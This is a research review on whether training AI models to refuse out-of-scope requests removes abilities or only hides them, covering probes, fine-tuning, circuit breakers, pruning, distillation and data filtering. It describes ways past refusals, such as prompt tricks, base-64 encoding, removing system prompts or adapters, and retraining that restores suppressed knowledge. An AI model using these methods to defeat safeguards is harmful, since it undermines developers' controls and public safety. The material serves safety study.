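| Probe on unchanged model | 91% | 19% | 93% | 4% |

The probe refused more unfamiliar requests than any other method for the language scope, and nearly the most for the maths scope, but it left the underlying language model unchanged. Anyone who ignores the probe's decision gets the general model back. A high refusal rate is therefore no evidence that a method has removed a capability. The system prompt also leaves the model unchanged, and someone can remove it by deleting a few lines of text.

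The other methods do change the model, but in this study they did so through a removable adapter, much like Sketchpad's. Yunis and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while the two thin matrices together have about 131,000 at the study's usual setting. Developers can merge the additions into the weights before release, but the original models in this study were publicly available, so a user could download those instead.

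In preference training, the out-of-scope pairs include the correct answer as the reply to avoid. The model learns to make the refusal more probable than that answer, but the answer can remain the second most probable reply. If Model G gave its refusal a probability of 99% and "Lisbon" 0.5%, it would almost never reply "Lisbon" in ordinary use, but someone able to block the refusal would probably get that answer.

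Some users can get past a refusal by changing only the text of the request, without changing the model's weights. Yunis and colleagues tried several such tricks, such as starting with an in-scope task or adding words that suggest the model has already agreed. Fine-tuned models and models with only a system prompt resisted these tricks poorly. Writing the request in base-64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, appeared to get past every method of making models refuse, but the replies tended to be generic phrases such as "Hello world!" or invalid code. Getting past a refusal shows a hidden capability only if the reply is also correct.

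A model's failures to refuse can also show what it still knows. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, made models decline questions about harmless topics such as rivers, then asked about narrower topics within them, such as the Nile. Most techniques produced refusal rates above 80% on the topic itself, but the rates fell by 19% on average for narrower topics. The drop was 7% for supervised fine-tuning and 21–26% for prompting and for steering, which shifts a model's activations while it runs. A model that refuses to discuss rivers but correctly describes the Nile still has some of the knowledge it was supposed to withhold. However, the study detected refusals by their wording and did not grade the other replies, so its figures measure how often refusal failed, not how much knowledge remained.

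### Changing the representation of a request

Circuit breakers seem a more promising way to remove an ability, because they act on the trunk. Training compares the model's activations with those of the original model on the same request. For in-scope requests, the loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, so it keeps them close. For out-of-scope requests, it is

max(0, cos(original activations, new activations)).

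The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training turns the new activations away from the old ones until the cosine between them is 0.

The resulting models often produce garbled text instead of a coherent refusal. When asked for a letter to a younger self, one model repeated "words" and "TV" over and over. Yunis and colleagues counted such repetition as a rejection, so the circuit-breaker rejection rates in the table include garbled replies as well as coherent refusals.

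A garbled reply shows that later layers cannot use the altered activations, but not that the information is gone. In a layer with only two activations, for example, a change could turn every pair through a right angle, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Each new pair is at right angles to the old one, which brings the loss to zero, but turning them all back recovers everything. Although real training is unlikely to produce such a tidy rotation, the loss can reach its minimum without any information being destroyed. Only a test of recovery could show how much information a particular model has lost.

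Yunis and colleagues also looked at where in a prompt each method changes the model's representations. A transformer computes a separate representation for each word or part of a word at each layer. The researchers measured the cosine distance between the original and trained models' representations at each position and layer, averaged over many prompts. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training changed only the representations at the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. Fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers showed both patterns.

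This suggests that a model fine-tuned to refuse still processes most of an out-of-scope question much as it did before. For example, the word "Portugal" in the middle of a prompt would have nearly the same representation as in the general model. The finding fits Jain and colleagues' proposal that fine-tuning generally puts a thin "wrapper" around an intact capability.

Cosine distance cannot show whether the answer survives fine-tuning, because it measures how far a representation has moved and not what can be read from it. A transformer produces the first word of its reply from the representation at the last position in the prompt, which is where fine-tuning made its changes. An answer such as "Lisbon" might still form there but be overridden by the refusal, or it might no longer form at all.

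The evidence for circuit breakers is even weaker on the requests that matter most. They had a much smaller effect on unfamiliar out-of-scope requests than on kinds seen in training, though still a larger one than the other two methods had. If large changes in representation removed capabilities, circuit breakers would have removed the least from tasks that nobody thought to include in training.

Yunis and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers resist tricks better because they leave no part of the prompt unchanged, whereas fine-tuning leaves "cracks" that users can exploit. That is plausible, but the probe also resisted most of the tricks well without changing any representations, so a model can be hard to trick and still keep every ability it had.

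*Steering to Say No*, a 2026 paper on configurable refusal, goes further in separating the refusal from the model. The researchers recorded an image-and-text model's activations on out-of-scope questions, first alone and then with the start of a refusal, such as "Sorry,", appended. They subtracted the first set's average from the second's to get a direction associated with refusing. They then trained a small extra network to shift activations in that direction for out-of-scope questions and leave activations for in-scope questions nearly unchanged.

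With 200 training examples each of in-scope and out-of-scope questions, the system usually refused more reliably than fine-tuning did. In one model restricted to biology, it refused 95% of out-of-scope questions and 0.5% of biology questions, while fine-tuning refused 54% of out-of-scope questions and no biology questions. Human raters found that the system refused between 79.5% and 99.5% of out-of-scope questions across all the models and subjects. Separating the two kinds of question was difficult. When the researchers left out a term that discouraged the small network from shifting both kinds in the same direction, the system also refused 97% of the biology questions.

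In one model's 25th layer, the shifted activations for out-of-scope questions formed a compact cluster, which may make it harder for later layers to tell the questions apart. But the original weights don't change, so switching off the small network fully restores the general model. Configurable refusal depends on this, because an operator who restricts a model to biology may later want it to answer physics questions.

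## Specialists made from general models

A specialist made from a general model starts with abilities that it will later decline to use, and it keeps them unless the narrowing destroys them. Training Model G to refuse does not require it to forget what it knows about Lisbon, and once it refuses reliably, forgetting would hardly lower its loss further. Refusing is also easier to learn than forgetting, because the model can give the same one-sentence refusal to every out-of-scope request, while forgetting requires changing thousands of separate facts. Fine-tuning uses few examples and small adjustments, which favours the easier change.

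Training on invoices may still damage other abilities by accident, which would weaken the argument. The argument also assumes that the specialist keeps the general model's weights. Fine-tuning changes them slightly, pruning deletes many, and distillation into a new network keeps none, so each method needs its own evidence.

### Counting letters in an artificial language

Jain and colleagues studied fine-tuning on tasks simple enough for them to know exactly what each model had learned. They used an artificial grammar to generate long strings of the letters a, b and c. Each input began with symbols for a task. After "count" and "a", for example, the model had to give the number of a's among the last 40 letters. In pre-training, transformers with about 3 million weights learned five kinds of task, all of which involved counting or locating letters. Fine-tuning then trained them only on counting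 b's.

In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could count the b's correctly in these strings by counting the a's and adding one. This method correctly gives three for "babcba", which has two a's, but it also gives three for "baac", which has only one b. Jain and colleagues call an old ability "weakly relevant" to a new task if it helps only through a coincidence like this, and "strongly relevant" if it gives right answers in general. They varied the relevance by changing how often the models practised counting b during pre-training, from 0.1% to 30% of the examples.

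Models with little practice at counting b took the shortcut. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, one of them scored 99.9% on strings with one more b than a and 0% on strings without that pattern. Its accuracy at counting a fell from 100% to 2.3%. Anyone who tested only its answers would conclude that it could no longer count a.

Jain and colleagues suspected that this kind of model still counted *a* internally and had learned a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. To find the wrapper, they estimated which neurons (here, single rows of a weight matrix) most increased the error in counting *a*, then deleted them. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count *a* but reduced its accuracy at counting *b*. This result holds for weakly relevant abilities after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, where each training step changes the weights very little.

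Choosing which neurons to delete requires correct answers for the old task, so the search itself supplies some information. Picking 15 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in a standard transformer of this size takes only about 160 bits, so nearly all of the counting ability must already have been in the fine-tuned weights. By comparison, Ramanujan and colleagues' method for finding an image classifier inside a random network had to decide whether to keep each connection.

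Probes gave similar results. The researchers trained a linear probe on the output of each of the model's six blocks of layers, and in most cases it could find the number of a's about as well as before fine-tuning. Accuracy dropped only when the old ability was weakly relevant and the researchers used the higher of two learning rates.

In another experiment, changing the prompt was enough to make some fine-tuned models count a correctly again. In pre-training, the models learned three symbols for "count", two of which appeared only in requests to count a. Fine-tuning then used the third symbol to teach them to count b. When a prompt used that symbol to ask for the number of a's, the models did badly. With either of the other symbols, models that had practised counting b often enough in pre-training counted a perfectly. Changing the prompt did not change the weights, so these models still had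 the ability after fine-tuning.

### Bringing the old task back

Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on their original task, a procedure they call reverse fine-tuning, and measured how long it took. They used a lower learning rate than in the original fine-tuning because a quick recovery from small adjustments is stronger evidence that the ability had survived. The control was a model that had learned to count b but never a.

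| Model | Approximate steps needed to count a accurately |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, old ability strongly relevant | 100 to 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned, old ability weakly relevant | 3,000 |
| Control that never learned to count a | 4,500 |

Each step used 96 strings, so even 100 steps required 9,600 examples. The control reached perfect accuracy only at the higher learning rate.

Strongly relevant abilities were clearly hidden. The result for weakly relevant ones is less clear, because recovering them took 3,000 steps, two-thirds of what the control needed. On its own, this suggests that fine-tuning removed a large part of the ability. But deleting a few neurons could restore the same kind of ability without retraining, at least after fine-tuning at the low rate. Recovery may therefore have been slow because small training steps are a poor way to undo a wrapper, not because most of the ability was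 gone.

These models lost their old ability as a side effect of learning a new one, whereas Model G's developers trained it specifically not to answer. In another experiment, closer to Model G's case, Jain and colleagues trained models to report the number of b's whenever a prompt asked for the number of a's. The ability to count a's came back about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning, and faster than in the controls, so training a model to fail at the task removed the ability no better than training it on something else.

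This may not apply to Lisbon. Counting is a single procedure, so one wrapper can cover every string, but a general model stores many separate facts. Fine-tuning might damage some of them and leave others intact, and an experiment on counting would not reveal that.

### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on language models with 91 million weights, trained on short children's stories. Each story came with a description that listed features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist, so the models learned to write stories with the features a user requested. The researchers then tried to remove the ability to write twists, using three kinds of fine-tuning data:

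- filtering, which leaves out every story with a twist;
- filtering with random labels, which also adds the "twist" label to some stories that have no twist;
- filtering with swapped labels, which replaces the label for another feature, foreshadowing, with "twist".

Next, they trained all the models on stories with twists. The control's pre-training data had included no such stories. A separate language model, which was 92% accurate on test stories, classified each new story as having a twist or not. The columns show the percentage of new stories with a twist after different numbers of retraining steps.

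| Fine-tuning data and learning rate | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Random labels, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Swapped labels, higher rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, lower rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Random labels, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Swapped labels, lower rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
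| Control, no twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models trained with random labels allow the fairest comparison with the control, because both started at 12%. After filtering alone, models still wrote twists in 44% or 69% of their stories, so there was less to recover. After 300 steps, the models trained with random labels wrote twists in 69% or 81% of stories, compared with 44% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had also reached 81%, as high as most of the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning had therefore left the models with a head start of a few hundred to a few thousand steps. That matters only if learning to write twists from nothing takes a lot of training, and here it took fairly little.

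The percentages are also noisy. All but one are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The loss is a steadier measure because it depends on how well a model predicts every word of the test stories. On stories with twists, the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached, even though the control learned to produce twists as often as they did.

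Probes on these models tested whether a story's twist could be detected from the model's activations. Probe accuracy stayed near that of the original model after fine-tuning at the lower rate, and fell somewhat more at the higher rate. This is evidence that the models could still recognise twists, an ability they would need, but which would not be sufficient, for writing them.

More recent work on larger models also finds that suppressed abilities come back quickly. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested models from three families after existing methods or a new one, LOCUS, had lowered their scores on questions about hazardous biology. Training a small adapter quickly restored the scores after the existing methods, but recovery was much slower after LOCUS. All of these methods are meant to erase knowledge, which is more than a developer attempts by only training refusals.

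### How the learning rate changes the result

The claim that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place depends partly on the adjustments being small. Jain and colleagues define fine-tuning as further training at a learning rate often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the pre-training average. They tested higher rates on transformers whose weights they had compiled, rather than trained, from a short program written to count occurrences of the letter "a".

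The researchers fine-tuned these compiled models to count b, using data without the shortcut. At a learning rate of 0.1, the models learned the task perfectly, and retraining at lower rates did not restore their ability to count a. At 0.01, they still reached about 99% on the new task, but the old ability came back easily. At 0.001, the old ability survived, but the models counted b correctly only 27% of the time. A rate of 0.1 could therefore destroy the old ability without harming the new one, but it is well above the usual range.

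The models trained on the artificial grammar were more robust. Even after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate the researchers tried on them, retraining at a low rate restored their ability to count occurrences of *a*. The reason for the difference is unclear, but compiled models have unusually sparse weights, so a large adjustment may break something the network has no substitute for. If so, the trained models are a better guide to Model G, and a higher learning rate would not reliably erase its knowledge of geography.

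Attempts to recover an ability can also fail because of the learning rate. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), which studied models trained to forget particular content, found that too low a rate recovers nothing and too high a rate wrecks the model. Recovery also depended on the data. Some models still seemed to have forgotten the content after retraining on other material alone, but recovered most of it once the retraining included the forgotten content. The compiled models show at least some independent evidence of damage. When fine-tuned at the highest learning rate, they stopped attending to the letter a unless the fine-tuning data offered the shortcut.

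### Pruning and the parity task

Pruning seems more likely to remove abilities, since it deletes parts of the network. Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Each input has some control bits, which select one or more subtasks, followed by task bits. Every subtask *t* has its own set of positions, *I*<sub>*t*</sub>, with no overlap between sets. The correct output is

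*y* = (sum of the task bits at all positions in the selected sets) mod 2.

Suppose there are three subtasks that read two bits each, in order, and the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1.

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 4 | 0 |

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on six simple subtasks of three bits each and on two combined subtasks. One joined subtasks 0, 1 and 2, and the other joined 3, 4 and 5, so each required computing the parity of nine bits. The researchers aimed to keep the first combination and remove the second.

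The researchers scored each neuron by how much deleting it changed the average loss on the 0-1-2 combination, then deleted neurons starting with the lowest scores. Performance on 0-1-2 soon deteriorated, but a little more training could repair it. They pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy. In many of these networks, they could then recover some performance on 3-4-5 as well. The result varied with the network's width and random seed, which sets the starting weights. In some networks, pruning for 0-1-2 reliably removed 3-4-5, while in others the two shared so many neurons that deleting one without the other was impossible.

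The researchers then tried preparing a network for pruning with a "group lasso" penalty. They trained it for another 10,000 steps on the 0-1-2 combination alone, minimising

loss + λ · Σ<sub>*g*</sub> √(Σ<sub>*i* in *g*</sub> θ<sub>*i*</sub>²),

where θ<sub>*i*</sub> is a weight, each group *g* contains the weights going into and out of one neuron, and λ was 0.001. The square root measures the overall size of a neuron's weights. A neuron that does nothing for the wanted task still adds to the penalty, so training shrinks its weights towards zero.

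After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the 0-1-2 combination, and they could not recover 3-4-5 at any level of pruning. The penalty probably did much of the erasing before they pruned any neurons. This fits the argument about loss, since discarding an unused ability lowers the loss under the penalty but not in ordinary fine-tuning.

The strength of this evidence depends on which examples were used in the recovery training. Michaud and colleagues describe that training only for the 0-1-2 combination, which got 1,000 steps with 5,000 examples each, and do not specify which examples they used to recover 3-4-5. If they used examples of 3-4-5, its return after simple pruning shows that part of the ability had survived, because 1,000 steps would be too few to learn a combination from nothing without practice on its simple subtasks. If they used only 0-1-2 examples,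 its return is even more striking. The group-lasso result is more sensitive to this detail, because failure to recover an ability is good evidence of removal if the training used the right examples, but weak evidence if it used examples of a different task.

Real models are harder to judge. Michaud and colleagues pruned handwritten-digit classifiers to handle only even digits, in some cases leaving fewer than 25 of 2,400 hidden neurons. A network that small has little room for other abilities, but the researchers did not test it on odd digits. They acknowledge this gap, and also that they did not test their pruned language models outside Python.

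One of their findings suggests that pruning a language model may remove less than its developers expect. They deleted parts of a one-billion-weight model, either at random or by choosing the parts that seemed to matter least to Python. After enough further training, the model recovered its performance on Python about equally well in both cases, so it apparently had no separate set of Python neurons. If its knowledge of French is spread out in the same way, choosing neurons by their importance to Python will not single out the French for deletion, and some of it could survive.

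### Distillation into a fresh network

A student network with random weights inherits nothing from its teacher except what it learns from the teacher's outputs. A common loss for distillation is

average over training inputs *x* of KL(teacher's output for *x* ‖ student's output for *x*),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they match. If the training inputs are all invoices, the loss has no term for French or geography. The loss for fine-tuning Model G on invoices has no such term either, but the result is the opposite. Model G keeps its French because nothing removes it, and the fresh student has no French because nothing supplies it.

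Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran an experiment that comes close to comparing Models S and G. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on the English text alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text. One student began as a copy of the bilingual model, and the other with random weights. Both came to match the English-only model almost perfectly.

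The researchers then trained all of the models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that began as a bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the others. The student that began with random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only control, which had never been trained on Korean. The same pattern appeared when the researchers aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Two models with nearly the same outputs can therefore differ greatly in their hidden capabilities, and in this experiment the difference came from their starting weights.

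A developer who already had a never-trained model would not need to imitate it. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with teachers that had learned the unwanted ability and then had it suppressed by one of three existing methods. These teachers recovered the ability quickly, but fresh students trained on their outputs recovered it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the never-trained control.

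It is also possible to keep some of the old weights. In a variant called UNDO, the researchers damaged the suppressed model before distilling into it, replacing its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*,

where *N* is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). The more of the old weights they destroyed, the longer it took to bring back the unwanted ability. For Korean the relation was roughly a straight line, with an effect already visible at α = 0.2. For multiplication and division there was little improvement below about 0.55. This is good evidence that the hidden ability resides in the inherited weights, because changing how much of them survives changes how much of the ability does.

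Damaging the weights also takes computing time, since the student has to relearn the wanted abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted recovery as well as one retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing. On a model with two billion weights, a milder version slowed the recovery of hazardous knowledge but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues think the score fell because they distilled too little, using text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data.

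### What a teacher's outputs can pass on

Lee and colleagues distilled their students on out-of-scope inputs (Korean text or multiplication problems) as well as in-scope ones, using a teacher that no longer handled the out-of-scope inputs well. A specialist's developers might instead use only invoices, but with a teacher whose other abilities are intact. The student would then train on less out-of-scope material, but the teacher would have more out-of-scope ability that its outputs could pass on.

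A teacher can reveal things because its outputs in distillation are usually "soft labels", which give a probability for every possible answer. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) tested how much information these labels can carry. The researchers labelled inputs 1, 2 or 3 at random, leaving no pattern for a student to learn, and had a teacher memorise all the labels. Students trained on the correct labels for part of the data scored about 30% on the rest, roughly chance. Those trained on the teacher's soft labels for the same part scored about 50%. The soft labels had passed on some of what the teacher had memorised about the remaining inputs.

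A student can learn a teacher's behaviour on kinds of input missing from the student's own training data. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), students trained only on plain handwritten digits acquired some of the behaviour of a teacher also trained on coloured ones. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) reports a similar transfer between subject domains, but finds that students often lose this knowledge when they later learn from other teachers.

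Language models can pass on a preference to other models through data that seems unrelated to it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained student models on the numbers. When student and teacher started as the same model, 97% of the students came to favour the animal more than any control did. Among those students, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of pre-training data both differed, only 19% of students favoured the animal more than any control did, and their median rise was 0.8 points. The effect is usually much weaker without identical starting weights, but it evidently doesn't require them, as earlier work had suggested it might.

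These results show that a fresh student can learn something beyond the inputs in its training data, but they are much weaker evidence that it could inherit a whole skill. Pre-training had already given the students in Tang and colleagues' experiments a concept of animals, so further training only had to shift a preference. A network with random weights would have to learn French from slight variations in the probabilities attached to invoice totals, and French contains far more information than a preference for bears. In the results on digits and random labels, the unseen inputs also closely resembled the training inputs. Such leakage seems most likely just outside a specialist's scope, for example with receipts or tax forms.

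Refusals are a more direct route for leakage. Suppose Model G's developers distil it into a fresh student and include the question about Portugal. With the earlier figures of 99% for the refusal and 0.5% for "Lisbon", soft labels teach the student to give "Lisbon" 0.5% as well, so the refusal passes on the fact. Training only on the refusal's text would prevent this, and so would suppressing the teacher's answer first. One of Lee and colleagues' results fits this explanation. In arithmetic, a teacher that still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right produced a less robust student than one that got 1.3% right, although the second teacher was also worse at the arithmetic it was supposed to keep.

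The position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a distilled student may match its teacher's main score and still differ in other respects, including which requests it refuses. A distilled invoice model could lack its teacher's French but still try to translate when asked, producing nonsense where the teacher would have declined.

A model described as "distilled" may not have started from random weights. Michaud and colleagues note that developers of language models often prune a large model and then distil into what remains. A student made this way starts with part of the general model's weights, as the bilingual copy did in the Korean experiment, and may recover old abilities just as quickly.

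## Specialists trained from scratch on bounded data

A specialist trained from random weights inherits no capabilities from a general model. If its training data covered only its own tasks, its refusals seem to hide no ability, and "I cannot answer that" is true. This argument is close to a proof for facts but much weaker for skills, because a network can apply a procedure it learned from one kind of data to another.

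### Why a fact missing from the data cannot be in the weights

Model S's weights depend on the random starting values, the output of the invoice program and the training algorithm. If Portugal moved its capital to Porto, the program would still generate the same invoices and refusals, and training would still produce the same weights. So nobody could work out from the weights which city is the capital.

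Information theory puts this more generally. Let *F* be the fact, *D* the training data, *R* the random numbers used in training and *W* the weights. The mutual information I(*X*; *Y*) measures how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, and it is 0 when the two are unrelated. Training calculates *W* from *D* and *R*, and a calculation cannot add information about *F* that its inputs lacked, so

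I(*W*; *F*) ≤ I(*D*, *R*; *F*) = 0.

The final "= 0" holds only if the data have no connection with the fact. Invoices generated by a short program almost certainly meet that condition, but the out-of-scope requests might not. If someone wrote "Book me a hotel in Lisbon, the capital of Portugal" as an example of a request to refuse, the training data contain the fact. Model S might then learn it, particularly if training also rewards the model for predicting the words of the request.

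Ordinary text is much harder to check. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its training documents were in English, but a few contained short French phrases, which were enough for users to get some basic French from the model.

The argument about Portugal doesn't apply to skills. Portugal's capital could be different without changing the invoices, but the rules of multiplication could not. A network can also learn a general procedure from examples that show only one of its uses. To total an invoice, Model S has to match each item to its price, copy numbers and carry digits. Any of these skills might help with a task it refuses.

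Skills also take up less room than facts. A few lines of code can describe how to sort any list, but a list of the world's capitals can't be shortened much. This may be why Zhong and Andreas's mostly random networks could learn to add but couldn't memorise many arbitrary pairings.

### Learning from brackets and sorted lists

Several research groups have trained transformers on procedural data with no language in it and then measured how quickly the models learned something else. Like Model S, these models started from random weights and were trained on rule-generated data, though they weren't built to refuse anything.

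In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) began by training two-layer transformers, some on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket had a matching closing one, and others on sorting, reversing, copying or removing duplicates from a list. They then trained each model on a new task, such as finding the value paired with a given marker among 30 pairs. On this search task, models without the earlier training reached about 10% accuracy, while those first trained on brackets reached 98%.

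The benefit depended on the order of the symbols. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled each training sequence, which kept the same symbols but destroyed the pattern. It also dropped sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. The models had therefore learned something specific, not just acquired weights of a convenient size.

The accuracy figures below show that transfer was selective. "Reversed addition" means adding ten-digit numbers written with the last digit first. The cellular automaton is a row of zeros and ones that changes according to a fixed rule. Attention layers move information between positions in the input, and the transformer's other main layers process each position separately.

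| Earlier training | Weights kept for the new task | Finding a value | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Removing duplicates | all | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Removing duplicates | attention layers only | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Cellular automaton | all | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |

Training a model to remove duplicates helped it learn sorting but made reversed addition much harder to learn. For finding a value, keeping all the weights from that training raised accuracy by less than 8 percentage points, but keeping only the attention layers and randomizing the rest raised it by almost 78. The attention layers evidently held something very useful for search, but the other trained weights interfered with it. Retraining the whole model would have revealed little of this, so a specialist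 may be closer to an out-of-scope skill than such a test suggests.

### Whether abstract practice helps with language

Language is a harder test because it requires an enormous number of facts about words as well as skills. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a model with one billion weights on strings of brackets and then on English. The brackets came in many types, and pairs of different types could overlap, as in "([)]". The model did as well after a total of 1.10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) as a model trained without the brackets did after 1.63 billion, which is 33% fewer.

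Hu and colleagues also looked for the cause, using a smaller model. After training it on brackets, they identified the half of its attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that mattered most for brackets. They then trained the whole model on English and switched off the other heads. The model predicted English better with only the bracket heads than with only a random half, so it was still using what it had learned from brackets. But models first trained on random strings, or on repeating strings such as "123123", predicted English worse than models with no earlier training.

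In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on what are in effect grids of coloured cells, where a small random network decides how each cell changes. A model has to work out the rule from earlier grids to predict the next one. Training on 164 million tokens of this data lowered perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, by about 4–6% in most of their tests. Ordinary models needed up to 1.6 times as much training to match these models. Gains on reasoning tests were mostly modest. On school mathematics problems, for example, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

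Jiang and colleagues report the largest saving. Their models matched the ordinary result with 55% as much data for web text, 67% for code, and 86% for written-out mathematics. When they kept only the layers that process each position separately and reset the rest to random values, the figure for web text fell to 42%.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on how much of this benefit is real in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They repeated the cellular automaton experiment and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity under the original conditions. When they changed the random starting values of the table that turns tokens into numbers, both models improved, but the ordinary one improved more, which closed the gap. Earlier comparisons may therefore have overstated the benefit of abstract data by using a poorly tuned ordinary model. Jiang and colleagues' test with shuffled weights doesn't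 rule this out, because it shows only that the trained weights contained useful structure, not that a better-tuned ordinary model would still fall short.

Stern and colleagues also found that training on abstract data never beat spending the same computing on English. That matters to anyone training a language model, but it matters less here because someone who obtains a copy of Model S already has its invoice training and needs computing only for further training. The relevant comparison is therefore between models given the same amount of English training, with and without abstract practice beforehand. Models with abstract practice did better after 50 million and 100 million tokens of English, even when the researchers tuned the starting values for each method, but the advantage had gone by 1 billion tokens.

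Abstract practice therefore seems to give a real but small head start that wears off. Even if the most favourable figure applied to French, Model S would need 42% of the text that an untrained network needs to learn it. A hidden ability would return after far less text, so Model S's French would be much closer to absent than to hidden. These experiments gave the models a new token table before the language training, because brackets and words are different symbols. Model S already has entries for the words in its invoices, so its head start might be somewhat larger. For narrow tasks such as finding an entry in a list, the head start could be very large, and calling the ability "absent" would be misleading.

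### When a narrow skill needs broad training

Michaud and colleagues found a case where, unlike in the examples so far, developers could not get a good specialist by training only on narrow data. They used the parity task from their pruning experiments, in which a network predicts whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. This time the inputs had 64 task bits. Four simple subtasks each depended on four bits, and a combined subtask depended on all 16 bits used by the simple ones.

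Of 40 networks trained on equal numbers of examples of all five subtasks, 27 learned the combined subtask within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined subtask learned it within 2 billion examples.

When computing parity, a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant positions still does no better than chance, because the last bit is as likely as not to reverse the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network trained on the simple subtasks can find the positions four at a time and then only has to combine four results.

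Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned faster than those with one. But 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer also learned the combined subtask, so the simple subtasks must help in some other way too.

If real skills work like this, developers must either train on narrow data and get a weak specialist, or train broadly and then deal with the abilities they didn't want. Suppose Model S could learn invoice totals only after practising bare products such as 14 × 3.25. Its developers would add the bare products to an early stage of training and teach it to refuse them later. The refusal would then apply to a skill the model had practised directly, much as in Model G.

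The experiment is weak evidence that developers often face this dilemma. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text. The "broad" data in their experiment was also not very broad, since each simple subtask was part of the combined one. An invoice model might need practice at multiplication for the same reason, but the parity result does not suggest that it needs geography. Kasliwal's arithmetic networks are a more worrying example because they did much better after training on Wikipedia, although they were trained only briefly on arithmetic.

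### Language models with one subject left out

Nobody seems to have tested how much training a large specialist trained from scratch would need to learn a subject absent from its training data. The nearest large-scale evidence comes from filtered language models, whose developers remove one subject from the training text. These models still learn many other subjects, and their ability to read, follow an argument and use neighbouring subjects should make the missing one easier to learn. Model S lacks nearly everything outside its one subject, so it would probably need more training than a filtered model to learn medicine.

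O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to lack certain biological knowledge that might be relevant to weapons, and used a public set of fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for that knowledge. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A second version sent some flagged documents to a small classifier, which could put harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

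Each question had four options, and always choosing the longest one was correct 46% of the time, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested each answer separately, without showing the alternatives. On this version, the filtered models scored at about chance, and their general knowledge was no worse than an unfiltered model's.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing subject, using up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. Their resistance was not due to being poor learners in general.

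Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid the suppression by circuit breakers, and the biological knowledge came back. The filtered models did not improve after the same training. The articles could not have taught either kind of model the answers, so the knowledge must have been hidden in the suppressed models, while the filtered models showed no sign of it.

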